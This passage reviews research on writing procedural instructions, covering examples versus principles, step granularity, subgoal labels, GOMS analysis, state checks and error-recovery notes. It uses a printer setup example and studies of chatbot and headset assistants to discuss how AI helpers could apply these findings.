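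The general instruction to type the character over and over was correct, but it could puzzle someone whose word needed only one press, as the word in the first task did. All 61 students in the experiment got this instruction. Some also got an example, a principle explaining how the computer searched for the character, or both. The example either matched the first task, like "airplane", or did not, like "telephone".

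| Added to the general instruction | Seconds for the first deletion | Seconds for the first word needing several presses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.5 | 13.0 |
| Principle | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| Matching example | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| Matching example and principle | 75.9 | 8.7 |
| Non-matching example | 60.6 | 10.2 |
| Non-matching example and principle | 42.6 | 9.1 |

For the first deletion, either a principle or a matching example alone cut the time by more than half, but people given both were barely faster than people given neither. Catrambone and Wachman suspect that people lost time trying to reconcile a principle that explained repeated presses with an example that needed only one. A chatbot that includes both could cause the same problem.

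The results reversed when students later met a slightly different task, a word that needed several presses ("mysterious"). Those who had seen only the example that exactly matched the first task were now the slowest, and all three groups given the principle were faster than all three without it. The exact times matter less than this reversal, because each group had only about ten people and the principle also made the text longer.

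None of the additions helped with the second task, which was deleting a sentence. Group averages ranged from under two minutes to four, mainly because people did not realise that a full stop counted as a character. Neither the principle nor the examples covered this. Writers need to know where readers will get stuck, which Carroll's group learned by watching them.

### Doing a task once and learning to do it

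Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone reviewed this research in 2011 and concluded that there is a trade-off. People do best on a first attempt with detailed steps and examples that closely resemble their task, but they learn more, and do better on new tasks, when the instructions are general enough that they have to solve part of the problem themselves. People usually avoid that effort if they can. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone found less research on whether principles help with a first attempt, because researchers tended to assume that most people would not bother with them.

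*Strategies for Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks* (Eiríksdóttir, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment that supports this conclusion. Duff and Barnard gave some people explicit instructions for a computer office system and had others work out what to do, either unassisted or with general information. The explicit instructions helped people learn the initial tasks faster and with fewer errors, but those people were worse at solving new problems with the system afterwards.

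Removing the effort can also cancel out other aids to learning. In two further experiments with the simulated video recorder, Duggan and Payne had the program light up the correct button on half of the tasks. Students made fewer errors on those tasks while they had the instructions. But reading several steps at a time helped them do a task later without instructions only when they had matched the words to the buttons themselves. An AI assistant that highlights the right button on a user's screen would probably have a similar effect, which is fine for someone who will never need the button again.

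Effort does not always help, however. Eiríksdóttir's thesis extended the knot-tying research to assembly tasks and to tasks that participants had not practised. People who had tried the knots before seeing the instructions did no better on new knots than people who had read the instructions first. On the assembly tasks, even the early difference between reading first and trying first disappeared. People may need a particular kind of effort, such as working out why a step is there, which trying to tie a knot without instructions may not involve.

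How much explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. Duggan and Payne describe a 1996 study by McNamara and three colleagues, who wrote two versions of texts about topics such as heart disease. One version spelled out the connections between ideas and the other omitted some of them. On questions that required reasoning, readers with good background knowledge did better after the version with gaps, while readers with little knowledge did better after the fuller version, presumably because they could not fill the gaps. The texts were not procedures, but Carroll's learners likewise coped best with gaps when the answer was on the screen.

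The same question can call for different procedures. Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. One has a single file to clean up before a meeting and needs to read first about saving a copy, then the exact menu names and the columns to select. The other gets a new file every week and wants to stop asking. It would help that person to know that the program compares only the selected columns and keeps the first row of each matching set, so they can work out which columns to select when next week's file looks different.

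The review describes ways to serve both purposes. One is to combine types of instruction, such as adding a principle to general steps. Another is fading, in which the first example is complete and later ones omit more and more steps until the learner solves the whole problem. Labels that group the steps under subgoals can also help people apply what they learned to new tasks. Fading suits a chatbot better than a printed page, because the chatbot can see how the person did before deciding what to leave out.

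The wording of a request often doesn't reveal which purpose the person has, and the ChatGPT figures suggest that both are common. A chatbot could ask, but every question delays the first step, and that kind of delay made the old manuals frustrating. When it doesn't ask, complete steps followed by a short principle are a reasonable default, since a person in a hurry can stop reading once the task is done. Kieras and Bovair's 19-minute lesson would not be worth the time for someone who needs to fire the phaser only once.

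Questions about starting conditions are more often worth the delay than questions about the reader's goal. A reader who only wants to finish the task loses a few seconds reading a principle they don't need, but may not be able to finish at all if the steps are for the wrong version of the program or a tool they don't own.

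## How much to put in one step

A procedure can match the reader's equipment exactly and still have steps that are too big or too small for that reader. Step granularity is how much action one step covers, from a single keypress to a whole subtask. A writer could divide the same actions for connecting a wireless printer into two steps or twenty-five.

Suppose the printer has a small touchscreen and the computer runs Windows. The coarsest version might be:

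1. Connect the printer to your Wi-Fi.
2. Add it to your computer.

That is enough for someone who has set up a printer before. It assumes the reader can find the wireless menu on the printer, knows which network to pick, and knows where Windows keeps its list of printers. A middle version names those places:

1. On the printer's screen, open Settings, then Network, then Wireless Setup.
2. Choose your network and enter the password.
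3. On the computer, open Settings, then Bluetooth & devices, then Printers & scanners.
4. Click Add device and select the printer.
5. Print a test page.

This reader only has to be able to follow a path through menus and type on a small screen. The finest version has a step for every tap and click, and begins like this:

1. Press the power button on the front of the printer.
2. Wait until the home screen appears.
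3. Touch the gear symbol.
4. Touch Network.
5. Touch Wireless Setup.
6. Touch the name of your network.
7. Touch the empty box under the word Password.

It would reach the test page somewhere around step 25, and it assumes little more than that the reader can recognise a gear.

A step that covers a lot can hide decisions that the reader may get wrong. Small steps take longer to read and make it easier to lose one's place. They also make the structure of the task harder to see, because a plain list of 25 steps doesn't show that the work moves from the printer to the computer at step 14.

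Smaller steps don't necessarily show readers the decisions they have to make, either. Many homes have a second network for guests, and a computer on the main network may not be able to find a printer on the guest network. None of the three versions helps the reader choose between the networks, not even the one that explains where to touch the screen.

### Letting readers choose the detail

*How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions* (Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair, 1984) compared fixed steps with steps that readers could expand. Forty men, about half of them experienced in electronics, operated six devices: a radio, a cassette recorder, a resistance meter, an oscilloscope, a box that flashed two lights, and a laboratory stimulator that almost nobody had seen before. The experimenters set all the controls to wrong positions beforehand.

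Half of the participants had to go through every step in order on a screen. The others saw only the task, such as measuring a resistor, and could open menus for more detail on any part of it. The lowest level of the menus contained the same steps, word for word, that the first group read.

| Average time to complete a task | Every step in order | Detail on request |
|---|---|---|
| People who had used the device before | 254 seconds | 185 seconds |
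| People who had not | 308 seconds | 331 seconds |

Educational psychologists use the term "expertise reversal effect" for cases where detail that helps novices hinders people who already know the material. These results roughly fit that pattern, though only the hindrance was large. Having to read every step slowed people who knew the device by more than a minute, while it saved the others only 23 seconds on average. Duggan and Payne also found what they call rather weak evidence of this pattern, as students who used video recorders more often tended to do better after reading several steps at once.

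Performance in the 1984 experiment depended mostly on whether someone knew the particular device. The electronics experts were faster overall, but on the complicated stimulator they took 374 seconds when they could skip detail and 269 when they could not. One of them plugged an indicator light into the wrong socket and then spent a long time adjusting the controls to make it light up. So a chatbot would probably get more useful information by asking whether someone has set up this kind of printer before than by asking whether they are good with computers.

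Asking people about their experience can also mislead. Many of the nonexperts said they had used a resistance meter, yet those who saw details only on request took an average of 463 seconds to measure the resistor, compared with 271 for those who had to read everything. Kieras and colleagues concluded that a little familiarity with a device is dangerous. Their averages leave out 14 of the 240 attempts, in which people failed or had to start again, so skipping steps may do more harm than the averages show.

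People's menu choices are at least as informative as their times. With the box of flashing lights, none of the ten or so nonexperts asked how to plug it in. Half asked how to attach the first light, but only one in ten asked about the second, apparently because they could apply what they had just read. Most wanted the full instructions for setting the dials. The same person using the same device therefore needed hardly any detail for some steps and a lot for others, so a single level of detail won't suit the whole procedure.

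### Labels for groups of steps

Adding detail to a step usually makes it more specific as well as smaller. "Touch the gear symbol" suits one model of printer, while "open the wireless settings" suits nearly all of them. In a 1990 experiment by Richard Catrambone, computer novices found specific instructions for a word processor easier to follow than general ones. *Training for Generalization* (Billman, Catrambone and colleagues, 2018) cites the same research as evidence that less detailed instructions can help people with new tasks, so there is a trade-off between doing a task once and learning it.

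Catrambone's later work offers a way to get some of both by keeping the specific steps but grouping them under subgoals, which describe what a few steps achieve together. Georgia Tech's *Easy as 1, 2, 3! Really?* (2018) illustrates the idea with two equations, 2x − 4 = 4x + 8 and 6x − 15 = 3x/4 + 2x. Both have the same two subgoals, isolating the variable and then simplifying, but the individual steps differ. A student who has learned the subgoals knows what the steps for the second equation have to accomplish, whereas one who has memorised only the steps for the first will probably get stuck.

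In experiments in the 1990s, Catrambone added short labels to worked examples to teach subgoals. People who saw the labels were more likely to treat the steps under one label as a unit, tended to use the labels when explaining their solutions, and did better on new problems. His 1998 paper reported some of these experiments and set out the theory.

*Improving Problem Solving with Subgoal Labels in Expository Text and Worked Examples* (Margulieux and Catrambone, 2016) tested this with 120 students who had little or no programming experience. The students learned to make phone apps by dragging blocks of code together. They read a general explanation, watched a video of someone building a fortune-telling app, and then built the same app from written steps. Some students had subgoal labels in the explanation, some in the example (the video and the written steps), some in both, and some in neither.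 The materials were otherwise identical.

Afterwards, without looking at the instructions, the students had to write out the 22 steps needed to add four new features to an app. Those who had seen labels in the example got 13.1 steps right on average, compared with 5.5 for those who had not. Labels in the explanation raised the score only for students who also had them in the example. Students with the labelled example also finished the lesson in 20.9 minutes instead of 23.7, although they had slightly more to read.

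The gap in scores is well over one standard deviation, while Margulieux and Catrambone put the usual benefit of subgoal labels at 0.2 to 0.3. They then repeated the experiment with another 120 students who could keep the instructions during the test. Labels in the example alone no longer made a difference, and only students who had labels in both places did better than the rest.

The second experiment is closer to how people use a chatbot, since the answer normally stays on the screen. It suggests that adding headings to a list of steps will do little for someone who can look back at it, unless the explanation uses the same headings. Putting labels only in the example also didn't make the lesson faster this time. There is therefore better evidence that labels prepare people for new tasks than that they help with the current one.

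Margulieux, Catrambone and Schaeffer (2018) extended the research to chemistry and statistics. Labelled examples helped in all three subjects, while adding labels to the explanation helped further in chemistry but had no effect in statistics. FORRT's online replication atlas entry, *Improving problem solving with subgoal labels in expository text and worked examples*, lists this as the only replication of the 2016 study and records its outcome as mixed. The mixed results concern the explanations, so the case for labelling steps is stronger than that rating suggests. However, two of the three replication researchers had also run the original study. In another experiment, 138 students used the same app-building software, and neither labels nor the order of the materials affected how well they solved new problems.

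Billman and colleagues tried grouped steps in a more demanding setting, with 27 engineering students and simulated equipment from the International Space Station. Students whose procedures had subgoals did better on one of the five operating tasks, which required combining parts of different procedures, and they wrote much better procedures of their own for testing a valve. But their training also differed from the other group's in several other ways, including the order of topics and the questions they had to answer, so the experiment can't show how much the grouping contributed.

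Research on how people divide up events gives writers some guidance on where to end one group of steps and begin the next. Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The Shape of Action*, describe evidence that people think of activities as actions made up of smaller actions. When people list what happens on a visit to a restaurant, they mention being seated, looking at the menu and ordering, each of which has its own parts. A similar structure appears when people watch films of everyday activities and divide them into units.

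Zacks and Tversky (2003), in *Structuring Information Interfaces for Procedural Learning*, applied this to instructions, advising writers to organise the upper level by objects or their large parts and the lower level by the actions on each object. In the printer example, the first break would come where the reader turns from the printer to the computer. They tested this advice, along with advice about pictures, on assembling a musical instrument and building a model, and the results only partly supported it. They concluded that such principles help but are not sufficient, and that designers should combine them with repeated testing, much as Carroll's group had done with the minimal manual.

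### Breaking down a task with GOMS

GOMS is a more systematic way to find the structure of a task. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell presented it in a 1983 book on the psychology of using computers. The name stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. A goal is what the user wants to achieve, and can contain smaller goals. Operators are the basic actions, such as touching a button or reading a word on the screen. A method is a sequence of operators and smaller goals that achieves a goal. When there are several methods, a selection rule determines which one to use.

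For the printer, the top goal is to print from the computer, and getting the printer onto the Wi-Fi is one of the smaller goals within it. There are at least two methods for that, using the menu on the printer's screen or using the manufacturer's phone app. The selection rule might be to use the menu if the printer has a screen and the app if it doesn't. The operators are the individual taps, and the 25-step version is written at that level.

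Analysts developed GOMS mainly to evaluate designs before anyone builds them. The reference page *GOMS Model (Card, Moran & Newell)* explains that an analyst can use the model to predict how long a task will take and how errors will affect it. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL* (Kieras, 1996) describes a notation for writing methods as numbered steps, precisely enough for someone to carry them out. The resulting description is close to a manual and can serve as a basis for training and reference material.

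Gong and Elkerton (1990), in *Designing minimal documentation using a GOMS model*, took that idea further by using a GOMS analysis to write documentation in Carroll's minimalist style and then evaluating its usability. A writer following Carroll's principles cuts whatever delays the task, and can use a GOMS analysis, which lists what the task requires, to check whether a cut has removed something the reader needs.

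GOMS analysis is particularly useful for exposing selection rules, because the analyst has to state when each method applies. Someone who has set up ten printers no longer notices choosing between the menu and the app, and is likely to write down only the method they use. A chatbot could make the same mistake by describing the touchscreen menu to someone whose printer has only two buttons.

But GOMS was meant to describe skilled users, who know the methods and rarely make mistakes. It can't be used to predict which operators a beginner will already know, so the analyst has to decide how finely to break down the task. It also treats tapping the right network name as one operator among many, even though a beginner is far more likely to make a mistake there than when opening the menu.

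### Where to split a step

These findings suggest that a procedure should start a new step where the reader has to decide something, can check the result, or is likely to make a mistake with serious consequences, and should group the remaining actions under a subgoal. This rule is an inference from several kinds of research, and none of these experiments tested it as a whole.

Decisions deserve their own steps because readers who skip detail may not realise that they have a choice to make, and without a rule for choosing, they may follow the wrong branch of the procedure. Checks help readers catch a mistake before it affects later steps. The expert who plugged the light into the wrong socket might have noticed sooner if he had been told to test it before starting on the dials. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A wrong tap that only opens the wrong menu is easy to undo, but selecting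 the wrong printer in an office can send a payslip to another floor.

Applied to the printer, the rule gives something like this:

To put the printer on your Wi-Fi:

1. Turn on the printer. On its screen, open Settings, then Network, then Wireless Setup.
2. Choose the network your computer is on. If you see a guest network as well, don't use it.
3. Enter the password. The screen should say that the printer is connected.

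To add the printer to your computer:

4. Open Settings, then Bluetooth & devices, then Printers & scanners, and click Add device.
5. Select the printer whose model number matches the one on the front of yours.
6. Print a test page.

The first step covers four actions because each screen shows the next thing to touch, and a wrong tap does almost no harm. The second covers a single tap but includes the choice that all three earlier versions left out. This version has only one more step than the middle version, and most of its improvement comes from the content of the steps.

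A reader who has never used a touchscreen would need more help with the first step. Most people can work out the taps from the on-screen menus, and Black and colleagues' results with their inferential manual suggest that working out such missing details can even help people learn.

### Why there is no right number of steps

A step isn't a fixed unit, so a program can't tell whether a procedure is good by checking that it has, say, five to nine steps. In Duggan and Payne's video recorder tasks, some steps took one button press and others took several. In the 1984 experiment, a step with an awkward physical action, such as plugging in a cord, took about 14 seconds longer than flipping a switch, after allowing for other differences. Such steps slowed experts less than nonexperts.

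How much instruction people need also depends on their expertise and the device. When people could request more detail, nonexperts opened an average of 50 screens of instructions for the oscilloscope. Experts opened an average of 1.2, so they usually read only the task itself. For the radio, everyone in both groups read only the task. A target of ten steps would have been too many for the radio and far too few for a nonexpert using the oscilloscope.

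How much people rely on instructions also depends on the kind of task. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone (2008), in *How do People Use Instructions in Procedural Tasks?*, measured how long 20 people looked at stepwise instructions while tying knots and assembling objects. They relied on the instructions more for the knots. Half said they normally read instructions first and half said they normally try things out first, but both groups used the instructions in much the same way. People's stated habits may therefore be a poor guide to how much detail they need.

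Readers also regroup steps themselves. In their third experiment, Duggan and Payne gave 40 students all 14 steps of a task at once. Half the students saw the instructions next to a simulated video recorder. The other half had to click a button to switch between the two. These students looked at the instructions only about eight times per task and carried out three quarters of the steps in groups of two or more.

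The extra click at first slowed them to 207 seconds per task, compared with 170 for the other group. When both groups later did the tasks without instructions, those who had needed to click were 20% faster and made fewer errors. Duggan and Payne prefer this arrangement to their earlier ones, which fixed the number of steps people read at a time, because the best number probably varies with the person and situation. For example, groups of three or four steps may be too large for some older people.

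A chatbot can adjust the size of its steps more easily than a manual can. It could begin with the six-step version and expand any step the reader asks about. This resembles the menus in the 1984 experiment and carries the same risk that people who wrongly think they know what to do won't ask. The chatbot should therefore let readers expand routine steps but keep decisions and actions with serious consequences in the main list. It may also be able to judge from the question how much detail the reader needs. Someone who asks how to give a printer a static IP address, for example, can presumably find the network menu.

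*Subgoal Labels* (2026), a guide from the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, already recommends that teachers use generative AI to produce subgoal labels for groups of steps. This would save a great deal of work, because Margulieux and Catrambone obtained their labels through a slow procedure. An expert solved a set of problems and justified each step to a novice, who took notes. The novice then reorganised the notes until they were sufficient for solving the same problems. The notes counted as complete only when the novice could also solve new problems without the expert's help.

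A language model can produce plausible labels in seconds, but it doesn't test whether beginners can use them. "Configure the printer" sounds like a subgoal, but it could describe almost any of the steps in the example. "Put the printer on your Wi-Fi" names a result, so a reader with a different printer still knows what the steps have to achieve. Developers could use Catrambone's method to test labels, by giving people the labelled steps for one printer and watching them set up another.

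## Checking progress and recovering from errors

Suppose someone following the six-step printer procedure picks the guest network by mistake. The printer accepts the password and shows that it is connected, so the reader moves on to the computer. Two steps later, the printer is missing from the list. The remaining steps no longer apply because they assume the printer is on the main network, and nothing on the computer's screen shows that the reader chose the wrong one.

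Trainees at IBM strayed from their manuals in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues saw them carry out one step and go on to the next without checking whether the first had worked. In 1984 Carroll and Caroline Carrithers had compared learning by the book to following a treasure map that begins with ten paces east, where anyone who misses a checkpoint no longer knows where they are. They compared working on a real task to steering by the stars, where a traveller runs into more cliffs and rivers but can always look up and correct course.

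The second IBM experiment roughly fitted this comparison. People who learned while doing real tasks made 9% more errors than those who learned by the book, but they spent only 3% more time recovering and the experimenter had to rescue them a third as often. Both groups lost a lot of time to errors, an average of 145 minutes out of five hours.

An error also becomes harder to trace the longer it goes unnoticed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied people reviewing multi-step tasks done by an AI agent. In three trials with a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first error, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. This happened even though they had a record of every step, with screenshots, whereas a cook whose glaze won't set has to rely on memory.

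### State checks

To help learners notice when they had gone off track, Carroll's group printed "Can you find this prompt on the screen?" on the page where learners chose their first typing task, followed by the prompt's exact words. Learners who found the prompt were very likely in the right place, and those who couldn't find it knew before pressing another key that they had probably made a mistake. If the page had simply stated that the prompt would appear, learners could more easily have read it without looking up than they could the question.

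The question may have worked as intended. By-the-book learners with the minimal manual spent 46 of the first 90 minutes coordinating it with the screen, compared with 31 minutes for those with the commercial manual. Across all four groups, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

People also look for this kind of confirmation when they have an AI assistant. In *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six people set up a hybrid meeting or made a mug cake while wearing a headset that displayed instructions and let them question an AI model. They often stopped, usually because they wanted to know "Is this right?" or "Can I move on?" rather than because they had forgotten the next step. A state check gives people this confirmation before they need to ask.

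A useful check gives a different result when the reader has made the likely mistake. After the password step, the printer procedure tells the reader to check that the screen shows the printer is connected, but the same message appears on either network. "The network name on the printer should match the one on your computer" would catch the error immediately. The check must also come while the reader can still act on it, unlike the test for crisp nuts, which comes after the slow cooker is off. And it must rely on senses the reader has, since "until golden brown" doesn't help a blind cook.

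Neither the IBM experiments nor the 1993 replication tested state checks on their own. In the replication, both the conventional and the minimal manual had a check at the same point in the search procedure. The conventional manual described what learners should now see and where, while the minimal manual had them look for the prompt themselves. The minimal manual's advantage therefore can't come simply from having checks.

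### Detection, cause and correction

A reader who discovers a mismatch also needs to know how to fix it. Carroll's group marked its recovery notes with small triangles so that other readers could skip them. Under the step for choosing a typing task, the first note was for readers who had typed the wrong letter and needed to press the backspace key. The second was for those who had also pressed Enter. They had to hold down the Code key and press Cancel until the first menu came back.

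The second note also covered a mistake that people made while correcting the first one. Cancel shared a key with another command, Request, and learners who forgot to hold down Code got Request instead. The note explained this and told them to hold down Code and try again. Some errors were also hard to recognise. If a learner typed a character that the machine couldn't print, the machine suspended the print job and showed a message so obscure that most people didn't realise they had done anything wrong. The group added text to help learners recognise and fix the error, and those it then watched recovered.

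Van der Meij and Lazonder turned such notes into a fixed formula of detection, then cause, then correction. In their search procedure, learners typed a word and then pressed F2. By that stage they were used to finishing everything with Enter, and trial runs confirmed that many pressed it here too. The note directly after the step can be paraphrased like this:

- **Detection:** If the code [HRt] appears after the word,
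- **Cause:** you have pressed Enter instead of F2.
- **Correction:** Delete the code with the backspace key, then press F2.

Because detection comes first, people who see no code can stop reading after a few words. The correction removes the code and then returns the reader to the procedure. The conventional manual also had a note here about pressing Enter. It explained that the program would search for the wrong thing, but not how to remove the code.

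The same formula works for the printer. After the step for adding a device, a note could read: "If your printer isn't in the list, it may be on a different network from your computer. On the printer, go back to Wireless Setup and choose the network your computer uses. Then click Add device again."

Van der Meij and Flacke (2020), in *A Review on Error-Inclusive Approaches to Software Documentation and Training*, give several reasons for placing a note right after the step where the error is likely. Readers catch the mistake before others pile up, and the note can be shorter because the writer doesn't have to describe the situation again. Seeing such notes regularly may also reassure readers that mistakes are common and not their fault.

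### Which errors deserve a note

Every error-recovery note makes the procedure longer, including for people who don't need the note. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that a manual can't both be as brief as possible and contain the most error-recovery information. Van der Meij and Lazonder's rule is to include a note when an error is likely to be frequent, costly or time-consuming to put right. Their search procedure has no notes after its first three steps, because the check that follows would reveal a mistake and learners could undo it with the general cancel key.

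A few types of error often make up a large share of the total, so a few notes can address many of the errors. In the second IBM experiment, 32 learners made 6,885 errors. The researchers sorted these into about 40 types, and five types made up over 46% of the errors. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated kitchen. In 55 sessions without assistance, people made 112 procedural errors, and 94 of them were of four types: preparing an ingredient incorrectly, leaving food unattended while it cooked, forgetting a step, and assembling things in the wrong order.

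Writers can't reliably guess which errors users will need help recovering from. IBM's commercial manual didn't explain how to recover from typing a wrong diskette name, an error that left the machine prompting for a disk that did not exist. Carroll's group suspected that the manual's writers had thought the key combination for recovering was too complicated for beginners. But it was beginners who made this mistake, and they were stuck without the combination.

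In an audit that van der Meij published in 1996, a third of software manuals had no support for errors. Chatbots are trained largely on existing text, which probably contains far more procedures in which every step works than procedures that cover what happens when a step fails.

### Does error information help?

In the second IBM experiment, the minimal manual targeted three of the five most common errors: choosing irrelevant advanced menu items, changing settings needlessly, and pressing Cancel without Code. Its readers made about 45 of these errors each, compared with about 73 for readers of the commercial manual, which was a statistically significant difference. Their total recovery time was only about 10% shorter, a difference that could be due to chance.

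The 1993 replication found a much larger difference in time. On the simple word-processing tasks, readers of the minimal manual spent an average of 302 seconds on errors, about 14% of their time, while readers of the conventional manual spent 835 seconds, about 35%. The number of errors differed less, at 0.57 per task compared with 0.84, and that difference was not quite significant. Readers of the minimal manual therefore seem to have saved time mostly by spending less of it on each error.

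However, the minimal manual's readers did not correct a larger share of their errors. Both groups corrected about 95% of their errors on file-management tasks and about half on simple word-processing tasks. Van der Meij and Lazonder stopped timing when a reader corrected the error or moved on with the task, so some of the time saved may have come from readers moving on sooner without correcting the error. They also report that the minimal manual's readers started more recoveries without a prompt from the program, but the table in their paper shows the opposite, so that measure can't support either conclusion.

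The manuals in both experiments also differed in other ways, so Lazonder and van der Meij ran two more experiments that varied only the error information. In one, reported in *Effect of Error Information in Tutorial Documentation* (1994), they gave 42 people a word-processing manual with or without its error information. People with the information were better at correcting syntactic errors, which roughly means carrying out the right command in the wrong way. But they were worse at detecting semantic errors, such as choosing the wrong command, and took longer to correct errors overall.

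The second experiment, reported in Lazonder and van der Meij's *Error-Information in Tutorial Documentation* (1995), had better results. It compared a manual with ample error information to one with hardly any. People with ample information finished training faster and were better at correcting errors afterwards. Both groups did equally well on ordinary tasks, so the additional text did not hinder learning them. According to van der Meij and Flacke, at 14% of the opportunities, people who had done a step correctly went back and made the mistake on purpose to see how the correction worked.

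Van der Meij and Flacke summarise both experiments as favourable, although the 1994 paper describes its own results as equivocal. They also acknowledge that research on error notes placed at the step is rare. In a 2000 study of online help, Pratt found that such notes had no advantage over the more usual separate sections on errors, perhaps because the users were not complete beginners. There is reasonable evidence that error information teaches beginners to correct mistakes, but less evidence that it helps people complete a task they will do only once.

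People who want to learn may benefit from making and fixing mistakes. In error management training, trainers give people difficult tasks with little step-by-step help and encourage them to treat errors as useful. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 24 studies, Keith and Frese found that people trained this way did no better during training but did better afterwards, especially on new tasks. This approach would be a poor way to help someone who only needs to complete a task, such as printing a boarding pass.

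### How much recovery could matter

Recovering from errors matters more as a procedure gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure has ten steps, a reader has a 95% chance of doing each one correctly, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the reader corrects no errors, the chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Now suppose the reader notices 80% of errors and fixes 80% of those. That recovers 64% of errors, so the chance that a step ends up correct is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.64, or 0.982. The chance of completing all ten is (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.64)^10, or about 83%. Varying how many errors the reader notices gives these results:

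| Errors noticed | Noticed errors fixed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| All | 80% | 90% |

The calculation multiplies the chance of noticing an error by the chance of fixing it, so both matter equally. A correction only helps readers who have noticed the error, and a state check without a correction shows them that they are stuck but not how to recover. If readers corrected half of all errors, as they did on the word-processing tasks in 1993, the chance of success would be about 78%.

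The calculation assumes that an error on one step makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. Real errors often cluster in certain readers. If half the readers never went wrong and the other half went wrong on one step in ten, average accuracy would still be 95% per step, but 67% of attempts would succeed without recovery. Many errors are also harmless, and some corrections cause new errors.

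### Where to put warnings

Recovery notes can't help with actions that can't be undone, so a warning has to come before the action. The IBM learners who switched off the machine too early showed this. If a precaution is an action, writing it as a step is probably safer than describing the danger, because hurried readers look for things to do.

Warnings should go next to the relevant step, for the same reasons as error notes. Someone who opens the instructions halfway through a task won't see warnings at the top, and someone who did read them may have forgotten them by step 8. But a warning that affects whether or how to begin belongs at the start. Someone about to reset a phone to its factory settings needs to know before starting that this will erase their photos, and should see a reminder immediately before the step that erases them.

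Writers can also prevent errors without a warning. Throughout the minimal manual, Carroll's group called the cancel command "Code + Cancel", so that the name included the instruction people kept forgetting. The group also wanted learners to switch off only as a last resort, so it replaced a draft line saying they could now start fresh with one saying they must start all over again and reload their programs. In a procedure for removing duplicate rows from a spreadsheet, a first step that saves a copy of the file protects the data better than several warnings about losing it.

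### What changes when the reader can reply

The writer of a manual has to predict each error and print a note for it. Someone using a chatbot can report what went wrong and get a new step, so the chatbot can leave out notes for rare errors. This works only if the person notices the problem and describes it well enough, and the chatbot finds the cause and keeps track of what the person has already done.

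A text chatbot usually can't detect a mistake in someone's kitchen, and people miss many of the errors in front of them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants noticed the specific problem in about half of the AI responses that contained an error. They accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they noticed the problem, but 90% of the time when they only suspected that something was wrong, almost as often as when they noticed nothing. These errors were in the chatbot's text, not in the participants' own actions, but the result suggests that people rarely speak up when they only vaguely sense a problem. A specific state check could prompt some of them to report it.

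People may also be reluctant to clear up a misunderstanding with a machine. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a conversational agent. Participants tried to clear up misunderstandings less often when they communicated by text, and even less often when they knew the words came from an agent.

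When people report a problem, they often leave out important details. *Helping the Helper* (2026) found that older adults' requests for technical help were often incomplete, vague or overloaded with detail. The requests led to correct solutions much more often after a language model rephrased them. Incomplete reports are risky because one symptom can have several causes. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) warns that a model's plausible first diagnosis can then anchor the rest of its reasoning. If someone writes only that the printer isn't showing up, a chatbot may start with the driver and never check whether the problem is the guest network.

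Software that can inspect the device avoids some of this questioning. *VIGIL* (2026) describes an IT support agent that runs its own checks on the user's computer. It needed no information from the user after the first description of the problem, whereas similar cases had taken a median of 18 exchanges between users and human support staff. The agent was weakest at finding the root cause, and this approach doesn't work for devices that a chatbot can't inspect, such as a slow cooker.

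Large collections of conversations give a rough idea of how often recovery works. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations of many kinds. When trouble arose, users corrected the model or gave it more evidence in about half of the conversations, and 61.8% of these attempts had a productive outcome. That figure may be too high, because when people reported on their own conversations in *MonitrLLM* (2026), some had failed in ways that the transcript did not show. They reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up questions and 12% of those without. People ask more follow-up questions when a task is hard or the first answer is bad, so this difference doesn't mean that the questions cause failure.

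Only a few studies have observed people recovering from errors while working with physical objects. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026), 20 people tried to repair a wooden box by connecting wires with crocodile clips, while an AI system with an animated face gave them spoken guidance. They first reported the colour of a sticker, which determined the right wires, and a green lamp came on once all four correct wires were in place. Nineteen people finished. They averaged 19.7 conversational turns when nine would have been enough, partly because they asked for clarification and struggled with the clips.

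The lamp was a good state check because it could not come on by accident, but it provided a check only at the end and did not show which wire was wrong. A check after each wire would have made the error easier to find. The study shows that people can complete a short repair through dialogue. It had no group with printed instructions, so it does not show that dialogue works better than a page with the same steps and lamp.

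Ye and colleagues compared RegulAR, a headset assistant, with a simpler one that had trouble keeping track of progress. In their main study, 12 people cooked scrambled eggs in a microwave and made a scented candle, using a different assistant for each task. Both assistants ran on the same AI models and received camera images, but RegulAR also kept a map of the steps that recorded which ones were complete and which depended on others. The simpler assistant kept telling one person to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the egg mixture ended up too thin.

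In the logs, the simpler assistant wrongly detected a skipped step 45 times, compared with five for RegulAR. When RegulAR found an error, it told people what had happened, why it mattered and how to recover. Van der Meij and Lazonder's formula is similar but gives the cause of the error instead of its consequence. Knowing the consequence helps people decide whether to fix the error, while knowing the cause helps them avoid repeating it.

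Participants rated RegulAR higher for recognising and recovering from errors, and 10 of the 12 said they would choose it for future tasks. These are opinions, which Ye and colleagues treat as exploratory. Half of the participants noticed delays, and some of the help came after it was needed.

Expert users may be harder to satisfy. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) tested a troubleshooting chatbot on a large live network. Its users rated it helpful in 68.1% of the cases they evaluated, but specialists from the equipment makers rated it helpful in only 43.8% of theirs. The specialists may have brought harder problems or been better at spotting bad advice.

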